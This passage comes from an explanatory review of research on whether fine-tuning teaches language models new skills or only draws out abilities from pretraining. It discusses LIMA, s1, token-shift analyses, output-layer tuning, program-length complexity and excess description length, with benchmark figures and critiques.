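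But a thousand examples is more text than it sounds. The training set had about 750,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly half a million words, about half of them from wikiHow articles. The comparison also left out the untuned LLaMa, so the preference figures don't show how much the tuning improved the model.

### What preference ratings measure

Crowd workers can easily judge whether a reply to a parent with a bored six-year-old is kind, clear and practical. They are less likely to notice a wrong date or a faulty step in a calculation, especially if the reply is well written. Their preferences therefore reflect tone, layout and length as well as knowledge. People preferred LIMA's responses to Alpaca's, which supports the claim that a model can learn a good format from few examples. The result doesn't show that the two models knew the same things, or that more tuning couldn't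 have taught them anything.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B, a later base model from Meta, on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time.

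The judge was GPT-4o, and a careful human might have checked the sums. The two measures also agreed on trivia questions that require combining facts, where the copy with task-specific training was both more accurate and preferred more often. Still, judging by preference can't establish whether tuning improves mathematics when it can so strongly favor the copy that is worse at it.

### Comparing models token by token

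Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the choices a model makes while writing. A language model writes one token at a time, each time ranking all the tokens it could write next. Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always using its top-ranked token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

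With Llama-2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues counted a position as shifted if the token ranked below third, and reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across three pairs of 7B models. The shifted tokens were often words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. In an answer about a dog breed, the two models mostly agreed on "Chihuahua" and the details of its weight and length. The base model could write the answer fluently if the researchers started it with "Thank you for asking! The".

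This is good evidence that the chat model's tuning didn't supply the fact about Chihuahuas. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the base model always continues from the tuned model's text. If that text already says to multiply the number of trips by the cost of each, the base model only has to continue from there. The most important step in the reasoning might occur at a shifted position.

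The method also counts every token equally, although one token can make a whole solution wrong. Suppose the two models disagree at random on 1% of tokens, and that each disagreement would spoil the answer. A 200-token solution would then have about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing no disagreement. Two models that choose nearly identical tokens can therefore get very different scores in mathematics.

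Lin and colleagues also tried to produce an assistant without any tuning. They wrote a fixed 671-word prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three example questions with answers: one about renewable energy, one asking the model to role-play a detective, and one about torturing a friend who stole money. The sample answer to the last is sympathetic but refuses to help. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

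| Base model | Plain prompt, no examples | Fixed prompt, three examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For Llama-2 7B, the fixed prompt closed 91% of the gap to the chat version. For the other two models, it did better than tuning. Much of this improvement seems to come from presentation. Llama-2 7B averaged only 3.18 with ordinary few-shot examples that had plain answers. Its average rose to 4.33 with the general instructions and Lin and colleagues' examples, which had friendly openings, numbered lists and summaries.

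The same prompt helps much less with mathematics. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested it on GSM8K. Llama-2 7B scored 3.7% without the prompt and 4.9% with it, while the chat version scored 23.0%. The prompt had closed 91% of the gap in ratings, but it closed only 6% of the gap in mathematics. For the 13B model it closed 43%, so the effect varies a lot between models, but the finding fits Lin and colleagues' warning that mathematics and coding may still need tuning.

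The base models may still have been able to do the mathematics. None of the three examples in the prompt is a mathematics problem, whereas the eight that helped so much in Hase and colleagues' GSM8K experiment all contained worked solutions. A few examples may be enough to elicit a skill only if they show that skill.

### Worked solutions to hard problems

If that is right, a small set of worked solutions should bring out much stronger reasoning in a model that already knows a lot of mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each with a long solution from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors.

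| Test | Before | After 1,000 examples | With budget forcing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 competition mathematics problems | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, 500 competition mathematics problems | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the researchers can add the word "Wait" to its text, and the model often goes on to check its work. This changes no weights, so the extra gain comes from elicitation, although on AIME the gain is only two problems.

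More data made little difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on their full collection of 59,000 questions, which took 394 hours of processor time instead of 7, it solved one more AIME problem than the 1,000-example version and scored about the same on the other tests. *LIMO* (2025) reports a similar result. Training on 817 problems raised a model's average score from 49.9% to 72.8%, while training on a much larger dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, raised it only to 58.3%. On OlympiadBench, the 817 problems raised the score from 45.3% to 66.8%.

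Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the model learned to reason from the large amounts of reasoning it saw in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. They compare this to Zhou and colleagues' view of alignment. They don't measure how much mathematics the pretraining data contained.

The model had probably seen a lot of math before fine-tuning, since it already solved 84% of MATH500. Chen and colleagues tested a much smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion weights, and before any tuning it scored 63.8% on GSM8K, against 3.7% for Llama-2 7B. Some of that difference may come from format, but even the chat version of Llama scored only 23.0%. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on a thousand competition problems would probably give much worse results than Muennighoff and colleagues got.

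Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model either, and its starting score reflects any mathematics training at that stage. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 examples can build on all the model's earlier training, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone supplied the reasoning.

The main limitation for supervision with easy data is that the examples weren't easy. The researchers took 384 of the 1,000 from datasets they considered good enough to need no more filtering. They chose the rest from questions that neither this model nor a 7-billion-parameter version could solve, favoring those with long solutions. *LIMO* also relied on carefully selected problems and reasoning. These results support the idea that a few examples can draw out what a model already knows, but they don't show whether easy examples can do the same.

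One comparison in *s1* does hint at the effect of easier data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 1,000 questions chosen at random before the difficulty filter. That filter removed more than half of the questions it was given, so the model could probably already solve many of the random ones. Training on the random set gave 36.7% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH500 and 52.0% on GPQA Diamond. Measured the same way as SGR, the random set produced about 43%, 73% and 35% of the selected set's gain.

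These percentages are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The random set differed from the selected one in variety and solution length as well as difficulty, and the 95% intervals for MATH500 and GPQA Diamond are consistent with no difference. If anything, the percentages suggest difficulty matters more here than it did for school science.

Only 53.6% of the training solutions reached the right answer, by the researchers' own grading. The researchers kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning, and the model improved anyway. So the gain can't have come mainly from the model learning the answers. It may have come from the model trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails.

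Whether that counts as teaching is debatable. Gemini Flash Thinking was better than Qwen at these problems, scoring 60.0% on AIME, and its solutions may have shown Qwen a method it rarely used or didn't know. A successor, s1.1, replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, another strong reasoning model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). In both cases, the examples reflected the methods of a model that could already solve hard problems, so a human supervisor who can only solve easy ones couldn't have written them.

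### Gains beyond the first hundred examples

If tuning only taught a format, scores should stop rising once the model has learned it. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with training sets of different sizes from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000 or more. They used tests with objective scoring instead of preferences. In all of them, scores kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law:

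score = *a* × *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *D* is the number of training examples, and *a* and *b* are numbers the researchers fitted to each model and task. A larger *b* means a flatter curve. The table shows the curve's predictions for Llama-3 8B, calculated from their values.

| Task and training data | *b* | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
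| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Trivia that requires combining facts (SubQA) | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Following detailed instructions, closely matched data (Conifer) | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Following detailed instructions, general data (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval+) | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 10% |

The gains are large for mathematics and trivia and small for programming. One would expect such a difference if some tasks depend on format more than others, though the small gains for programming are surprising. Data quality also matters, since the two instruction-following datasets give different curves on the same test.

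Each curve summarizes only a few data points, and the trivia prediction for 1,000 examples is 8 percentage points below the 36% that the researchers measured in another experiment, perhaps because that test has only 100 questions. A power law also can't hold forever, since the mathematics curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples. But that curve rules out the claim that performance on GSM8K levels off after about a hundred examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same trend on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, so memorized test questions don't explain it.

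To find out what was improving, they also collected the wrong answers to mathematics and trivia questions from models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all the available examples, and used GPT-4o to label each for format and reasoning errors. Almost all the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more examples, as did arithmetic errors in mathematics.

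This is strong evidence against the format reading, if format means only layout. The researchers go further and argue that the models' capabilities can't come entirely from pretraining, because the number of reasoning errors closely tracks the total number of wrong answers. That correlation adds little, because a wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains an error of reasoning or arithmetic, so the two numbers would fall together whatever the cause. A model would also make fewer reasoning errors whether it had learned a new skill or was using an existing one more reliably. The researchers allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

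A comparison with few-shot prompting suggests that at least part of the rise is slow elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues' curve for Llama-2 70B predicts 44% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on 100 examples and reaches 56% at nearly 600. Hase and colleagues got 56.2% from the same base model with eight examples in the prompt. The prompts and scoring methods differed, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. But if a model can reach a score with eight examples and no change to its weights, it already has the mathematics needed for that score, and fine-tuning on hundreds of examples is just a slower way of getting the model to use it.

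Gains beyond that point are harder to interpret. The curve rises to 61% at 1,000 examples, but a prompt with eight examples may not have elicited everything the model could do. The further gains might reflect new skill, or skill that a better prompt would have brought out.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues looked for the superficial part of alignment inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the final one converts the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues adjusted only this final layer of a base model, so that its predictions came as close as possible to those of the tuned version. They call what this adjustment can capture superficial knowledge. The adjustment can change which token the model chooses but not how the earlier layers process the text.

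The adjustment removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as full tuning did in the two Llama-2 models. It fell short of full tuning on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how often models repeat common human falsehoods. Chen and colleagues counted TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: output layer only | GSM8K: tuned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: output layer only | TruthfulQA: tuned |
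|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

For the Llama-2 models, the output layer accounts for 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. In mathematics, it accounts for only about a quarter of the gain for Mistral and about two-fifths for Qwen. The TruthfulQA figures come from 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

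In one test problem, Toula buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. With a new output layer, it begins "To find the total cost" and correctly calculates $204, $160 and $330, but then adds them up to $894. The chat model makes the same calculations and gets the right total, $694. Starting with a different phrase was enough to make the base model multiply, which it evidently knew how to do, but not to make it add correctly. The two totals differ by one digit, so a comparison of token choices would have counted the error as a single shifted position.

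Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also includes deeper knowledge, which involves reasoning and combining information from different parts of the text. The gap shows that alignment changes more than word choice, but tuning may not have taught the model anything new, because bringing out an existing skill may also require changes to earlier layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuning changes the final layers most, but that changing only the middle layers worked best for GSM8K. On the 7B model OLMo2, this gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for a standard method that adjusts all the layers. The most useful changes for mathematics therefore seem to happen well before the output layer, whether they teach new skills or bring out existing ones.

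Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports elicitation more directly. They learned a similar adjustment from the 7B Llama-2 models, using only the scores of the highest-ranked tokens, and applied it to the 13B model. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose to 11.1%, and the 13B model's rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. Nothing in the adjustment came from the 13B model, so that model's additional correct answers must have come from abilities it already had.

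On TruthfulQA, changing how Llama-2 7B chooses its words nearly doubled its share of true and informative answers, so the model must often have had the true answer available when it gave a popular mistake. This fits the truth-seeking reading, but it also fits a broader version of the format reading, in which the model imitates a careful assistant, and careful assistants repeat fewer myths. The two readings would predict different answers to questions that careful writers usually get wrong, and TruthfulQA doesn't isolate those questions.

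### Whether few examples rule out teaching

Even if a few examples are enough, as results like LIMA and s1 suggest, it doesn't follow that the examples taught nothing, though people often infer this. A student who is good at algebra but has never seen the quadratic formula could learn it from one easy worked example, and then solve much harder quadratic equations.

A language model could learn a compact procedure in the same way. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning adds. A thousand solutions from a strong model, each with several pages of reasoning, can convey far more than a thousand one-letter answers. A better measure would be how much information the model needs to take from the examples, or the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to the task.

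The small size of a training set is much better evidence that it didn't teach a model facts than that it didn't teach other things. The same is true of Hase and colleagues' science questions. LIMA's training set could have covered only a tiny part of what people might ask it, so pretraining must have supplied nearly all the facts in its answers.

Continued gains don't prove teaching either, since fine-tuning can be slow to elicit a skill. Matching a large dataset's results with a small, carefully selected one doesn't settle the question. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training with rewards on 1,389 selected problems worked as well as training on the full 8,523, but the other problems could have been redundant whether the training taught skills or elicited them.

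Comparing models with different pretraining is more informative than counting examples. Raghavendra and colleagues' curves predict that 1,000 GSM8K examples would bring Llama-2 7B to 15%, Mistral 7B to 33% and Llama-3 8B to 48%. The models are about the same size and received the same training examples, so most of the difference must come from pretraining. The simplest explanation is that the better models already had more skill to elicit. Raghavendra and colleagues instead favor the explanation that these models were better prepared to learn from the examples. Under either explanation, easy examples would help a model with poor pretraining much less.

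## Measuring how much information tuning adds

Counting examples doesn't measure how much information each one contains, which researchers express in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so the answer to a four-option question gives 2 bits to someone who has no idea which option is right. A thousand such answers give 2,000 bits. If each of Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand worked solutions had 4,000 tokens and the average token carried half a bit, the solutions would give 2 million bits.

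Scores before and after training aren't enough to tell whether tuning taught a model something or drew out what it already knew, because two models can make the same gain from the same 100 labels, one after the first two labels and the other gradually. Researchers have tried to measure how much information tuning adds in three ways: the length of the shortest program that gets a model to do the task, the number of bits the model absorbs from its training labels, and the number of weights that have to change. If tuning only elicits what a model already has, all three numbers should be small.

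### Task complexity

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because people disagree about what it predicts. Some supporters cite small training sets as evidence, others cite prompts that leave the weights unchanged, and others cite methods that train less than 1% as many weights as the model has. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues think it predicts that scores will level off early, and find that they don't. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis as a claim about the length of computer programs.

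They define a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, with a probability for each input and a rule for scoring each output. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

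This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of grade-school word problems, it would need rules for reading English, planning the steps and doing the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that can also use a model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

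The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks with a high C(T_δ), a pretrained model makes C(T_δ | θ) small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cutoff for "small", so they plot program length against performance instead.

Including δ in the definition removes part of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A model might need very little information to reach 70% on a test and a great deal to reach 80%. Its scores would then keep rising with more data, even though most of the improvement required little information.

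No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. But any program that reaches the required score gives an upper bound on the complexity, since the shortest one can't be longer. The researchers wrote three kinds of program, one for each type of evidence that supporters of the hypothesis use.

| What the program contains | What it does | Where it tended to work best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt with solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Puts the prompt before each question | The shortest programs |
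| A compressed set of training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then gives it the questions | Programs of medium length |
| The weights of an adapter, a small trained addition to the model | Attaches the adapter, then gives the model the questions | The longest programs |

A method called arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to compress text, giving likelier text shorter codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. The program can decode the text because it has the same model. A prompt therefore adds little to the length of the program if the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

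### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, which have 7 billion and 32 billion. After pretraining, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any examples. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

That is 545 bytes, the size of 545 characters of plain text, and most of it is code. The script for running the model without examples takes 2,952 bits, so reaching 72.2% required only about 1,400 more. If the program used a prompt, as the best very short programs did, its script took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt about 650. Those 650 bits seem too few to teach a model to read word problems and plan their solutions, but they could easily show it that the text should contain worked solutions.

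Translation gave a similar result. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. IFEval tests instruction following with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase. Reaching the best scores on it took slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

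The later gains on GSM8K also took many more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one image file. The last 6 points took about 275 times as many bits as everything up to 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. The gain up to 72.2% is almost certainly elicitation. The rest could be teaching, or elicitation by programs much longer than they need to be.

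Program length also bears on Chen and colleagues' experiment, which changed only a model's output layer and counted whatever improved as superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this method to Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. An ability that the output layer can't bring out may still take very few bits to elicit if the program can change something else, such as the prompt. This possibility weakens the argument that Chen and colleagues' remaining gains in mathematics must have involved deeper knowledge.

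Counting bits in the changed weights can instead overstate how much information tuning adds. Earlier research compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its tuned version to about 1 bit per weight. At that rate, the difference for SmolLM3 would take up 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in this study takes up about 30 million. Tuning can't have added a hundred times more information about the task than the examples contained.

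### Before and after post-training

To separate the contribution of pretraining, the researchers ran the same search on Olmo3-7B with random weights. Without pretraining, the tuning data was almost useless for mathematics, and the best program reached 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. On IFEval, the score was 26.6% without pretraining and 68.5% with it.

The pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, about 6.2 gigabytes, before its GSM8K score stopped rising. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

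The figure of 50 billion bits is probably far too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, each stored with 16 bits, so a program of that size could contain a complete replacement for the model. A much shorter program could produce the same new weights by repeating the training. It would need to contain the training instructions and about 30 million bits of training data, which is less than a thousandth of the reported length.

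The fall in complexity after post-training is also difficult to interpret. The developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. SmolLM3's data, for instance, contained synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set. The post-trained model's weights may therefore already have contained information that a program had to supply to the pretrained model. That would shorten the program whether the information teaches a skill or elicits one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and ran further tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

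SmolLM3's post-training wasn't small either, at 37.5 billion tokens. Between the first stage of pretraining and post-training, its developers also trained the model on another 3.2 trillion tokens. For most of their experiments, the researchers used pretrained checkpoints from the end of the first stage. If they did so here too, the comparison includes the effect of those 3.2 trillion tokens.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%. If the pretrained model already had everything it needed, some program should have brought its GSM8K score close to 82.8%, but no program the researchers tried did so. Either post-training taught the model something, or the search missed a better program.

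### What a short program proves

A short program is good evidence that a model needs little extra information, but that information could still be a compact new skill. A program that multiplies two numbers is short even without a language model, so we would learn almost nothing about the model from a low C(T_δ | θ) for multiplication. The definition therefore also requires C(T_δ) to be high. But nobody has measured C(T_δ) for these tasks, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves them without a pretrained model. The 1.1% score with random weights shows only that these training methods fail without pretraining, so it doesn't establish that C(T_δ) is high.

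The choice of programming language matters too. In theory, changing the language alters every program's length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for very long programs but may not be for one of 4,358 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code in its libraries, including one that performs the compression. This seems reasonable for comparing programs, but it makes the absolute number of bits somewhat arbitrary.

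It is also unclear how close the measured lengths are to the shortest possible ones. The researchers tried to shorten them by storing a few training examples, along with numbers that controlled how strongly each batch affected each part of the model. After extensive experiments, this did no better than the simpler methods. The measured lengths may already be close to the shortest possible, or the failure may be specific to this method.

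The most serious limitation for supervision is that the length leaves out the work of finding the program. The adapters, for example, came from training on the full dataset, which for GSM8K was an extended set of 395,000 examples, but the researchers counted only the finished adapter. A four-digit code contains about 13 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try thousands of combinations and needs to be able to tell when the lock opens. Similarly, a short prompt may exist that makes a model answer graduate-level physics questions correctly, but a supervisor who can't check the answers has no obvious way to recognize it.

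### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length (EDL), is how much of the information in the training labels made the model better at predicting new ones. It uses the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 2 bits if that probability is 1/4 and 1 bit if it is 1/2.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has the training questions and their labels, while Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, so the number of bits she needs equals the model's loss on that label. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. Alice sends the second label using the updated model, and they continue until Bob has all *n* labels. The total number of bits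 she has sent is

loss on label 1 before training + loss on label 2 after one update + … + loss on label *n* after *n* − 1 updates

They may then train on the same labels several more times, but Alice doesn't have to send anything else. Now suppose she wants to send another *n* labels, for new questions from the same source. Each costs her the final model's average loss on questions it hasn't seen, so together they cost *n* times that loss. EDL is the difference between the two totals:

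EDL = Σ (loss on each label before the update on it) − *n* × (final test loss)

The second total is the uncertainty that remains after training. Subtracting it leaves the information the model absorbed from the first set of labels and can use on new questions.

In a hypothetical example with 100 four-option questions, two models start out guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question. Both end with a test loss of 0.5 bits per question, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 71%.

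| | Loss during training | Total for 100 labels | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 2 bits, then 1 bit, then 0.5 for the other 98 labels | 52 bits | 50 bits | 2 bits |
| Gradual model | Falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.5 | 125 bits | 50 bits | 75 bits |

The models were trained on the same number of labels and improved by the same amount, but the gradual one absorbed far more information during training. The fast model could probably do the task already and only had to identify which task it was, while the gradual one seems more likely to have been learning the material.

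However, EDL also depends on how researchers train the model. For example, if they cut the learning rate, the size of each update, to a tenth, the model improves more slowly. Its early losses then add up to more, even if it eventually reaches the same test loss. The gradual model in the table could be the fast model with a lower learning rate, in which case its 75 bits would reflect slow elicitation rather than teaching. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training procedure when comparing EDL across models or tasks.

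A low EDL also needs careful interpretation, because the model can't absorb more information than the labels contain. Ten labels that take 2 bits each to encode can't produce an EDL above 20 bits, whatever the model learns from them. The useful comparison is between the bits absorbed and the size of the improvement.

EDL also counts only the labels, since Bob already has the questions. In Hase and colleagues' experiment with trivial examples about dish soap and the sky, the examples' subject seemed to affect the model's answers. Some of the information about the subject comes from the questions, so EDL would not count it. Program length would, because a program has to contain the whole prompt.

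If no update makes the model worse on average, EDL can't be negative on average. A negative value means training made the model worse at predicting new labels. The damage that Kordi and colleagues found after training on some difficulty levels would probably have shown up as negative EDL if they had tested on questions from the level used for training.

### What elicitation and teaching look like in EDL

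Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to work out what EDL should look like when training elicits and when it teaches. In the simplest, the labels are random. Each label for a four-option question takes 2 bits to encode at the start of training, and new random labels still take 2 bits each at the end. A hundred training labels therefore take 200 bits, a hundred new ones also take 200, and EDL is zero. Even if the model has memorized all the training labels, this doesn't help it predict the new ones.

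Training with random labels can still affect performance on the real task. Pan and colleagues' randomly labeled examples helped models predict the true labels. EDL wouldn't measure that improvement if the test labels were also random.

For pure elicitation, suppose again that the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and that a model knows eight equally likely ways to respond, each giving a different answer. The first label takes 3 bits to encode and rules out seven of the eight, so every later label takes no bits. Total EDL is 3 bits however many examples follow. With *n* examples, EDL per example is 3/*n* bits, which falls from the start.

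Donoway and colleagues' model of teaching is the one in which each example shows one of *K* concepts at random. If a label costs 1 bit until the model has seen that concept and nothing afterwards, then for a large *K*

EDL ≈ *K* × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) × e^(−*n*/*K*)] bits

With 100 concepts, encoding the first ten labels takes about 9.5 bits. The model has then learned only about 10% of the concepts, so encoding ten new labels would still take about 9 bits, and EDL is less than half a bit. As the model learns more concepts, each example becomes more useful for predicting other labels. EDL per example rises until there are about 1.8 times as many examples as concepts, then falls because most new examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

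Most real tasks also require a model to learn some format. Suppose learning the format takes 3 bits, all from the first example, and the model also has to learn 100 concepts. The last column of the table adds the bits for the format to the bits for the concepts.

| Number of examples | Format only, bits per example | 100 concepts only, bits per example | Both, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
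| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The early fall in the last column comes from the format and the later rise from the concepts, so an experiment that stopped at 25 examples would look like pure elicitation. Donoway and colleagues call the early phase a transient because it disappears once the model has learned the format. In their main text, EDL per example falls at first, but in their appendix's calculation it rises while the model is still learning the format. The two are consistent if the format takes only a few examples to learn, because the rise would then end almost immediately.

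To remove the transient, they suggest counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the model the format before measuring. Either method would help with GSM8K, where format probably accounts for much of the early improvement.

EDL does not show how a model makes its predictions. Donoway and colleagues point out that it would be high both for a model that understood the subject and for one that found a statistical shortcut, as long as both predicted new labels equally well.

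### Changing what the model already knows

The toy models assume a difference between elicitation and teaching, so testing whether EDL can detect that difference requires a model whose prior knowledge researchers control. The companion study, *Bits That Count*, uses such a model, and Donoway and colleagues summarize the results.

In the most informative test, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators (12 × 7), before measuring how much information it absorbed on a related task. EDL rose at first when the model lacked this preparation, matching the teaching pattern, but fell from the start when the model had it, matching the elicitation pattern. The preparation also lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

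This is stronger evidence than a comparison between models such as Llama-2 and Llama-3, which differ in many ways, because the researchers kept the target task the same and changed what the model had learned beforehand. The result supports the idea that drawing out a skill takes much less information than teaching it. However, the earlier training might also have made the model familiar with numerical answers. The best way to rule this out as an explanation would be to compare the model with a copy that had learned a different operation in the same notation.

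As a further check, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and trained the models just as they would with correct labels. EDL fell almost to zero, so it wasn't simply measuring how much training took place.

The patterns appeared in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks in *Bits That Count* included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The science questions are the closest to Hase and colleagues' data. But it is much harder to control what a model knows about science than whether it has learned multiplication, because scientific facts are scattered throughout the pretraining text.

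The study also found that adapters started to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning when EDL per trained weight exceeded a threshold. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when the task elicited an existing ability and more than 1 bit when it taught a new one.

For comparison, other papers have measured how much information a model's weights can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) used sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. Adapters needed very long training to reach capacity. After 16,000 steps, they had stored 14% to 34% less than after the longest runs, which had 256,000 steps. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated a capacity of 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge.

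An adapter that fails at around 1 bit per weight while learning a new skill may therefore be running out of capacity. One that fails at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight while eliciting an old skill uses only a small fraction of its estimated capacity, so something else is probably limiting it. For instance, a small adapter may be unable to make the right kind of change to the rest of the network. Donoway and colleagues treat the explanation of the thresholds as an open question.

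### Training a handful of weights

A simpler way to limit how much a model can learn is to let only a few of its weights change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses this method. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed fit an S-shaped curve as the number of trained weights increased.

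At 16 bits per weight, 10 to 100 weights can hold 160 to 1,600 bits. This range includes the 1,400 bits that the GSM8K program needed beyond the script for running the model, although the two methods have little in common. Even 10,000 weights would hold only 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. The result held across several types of task, model sizes and model families, and for models trained to reason at length.

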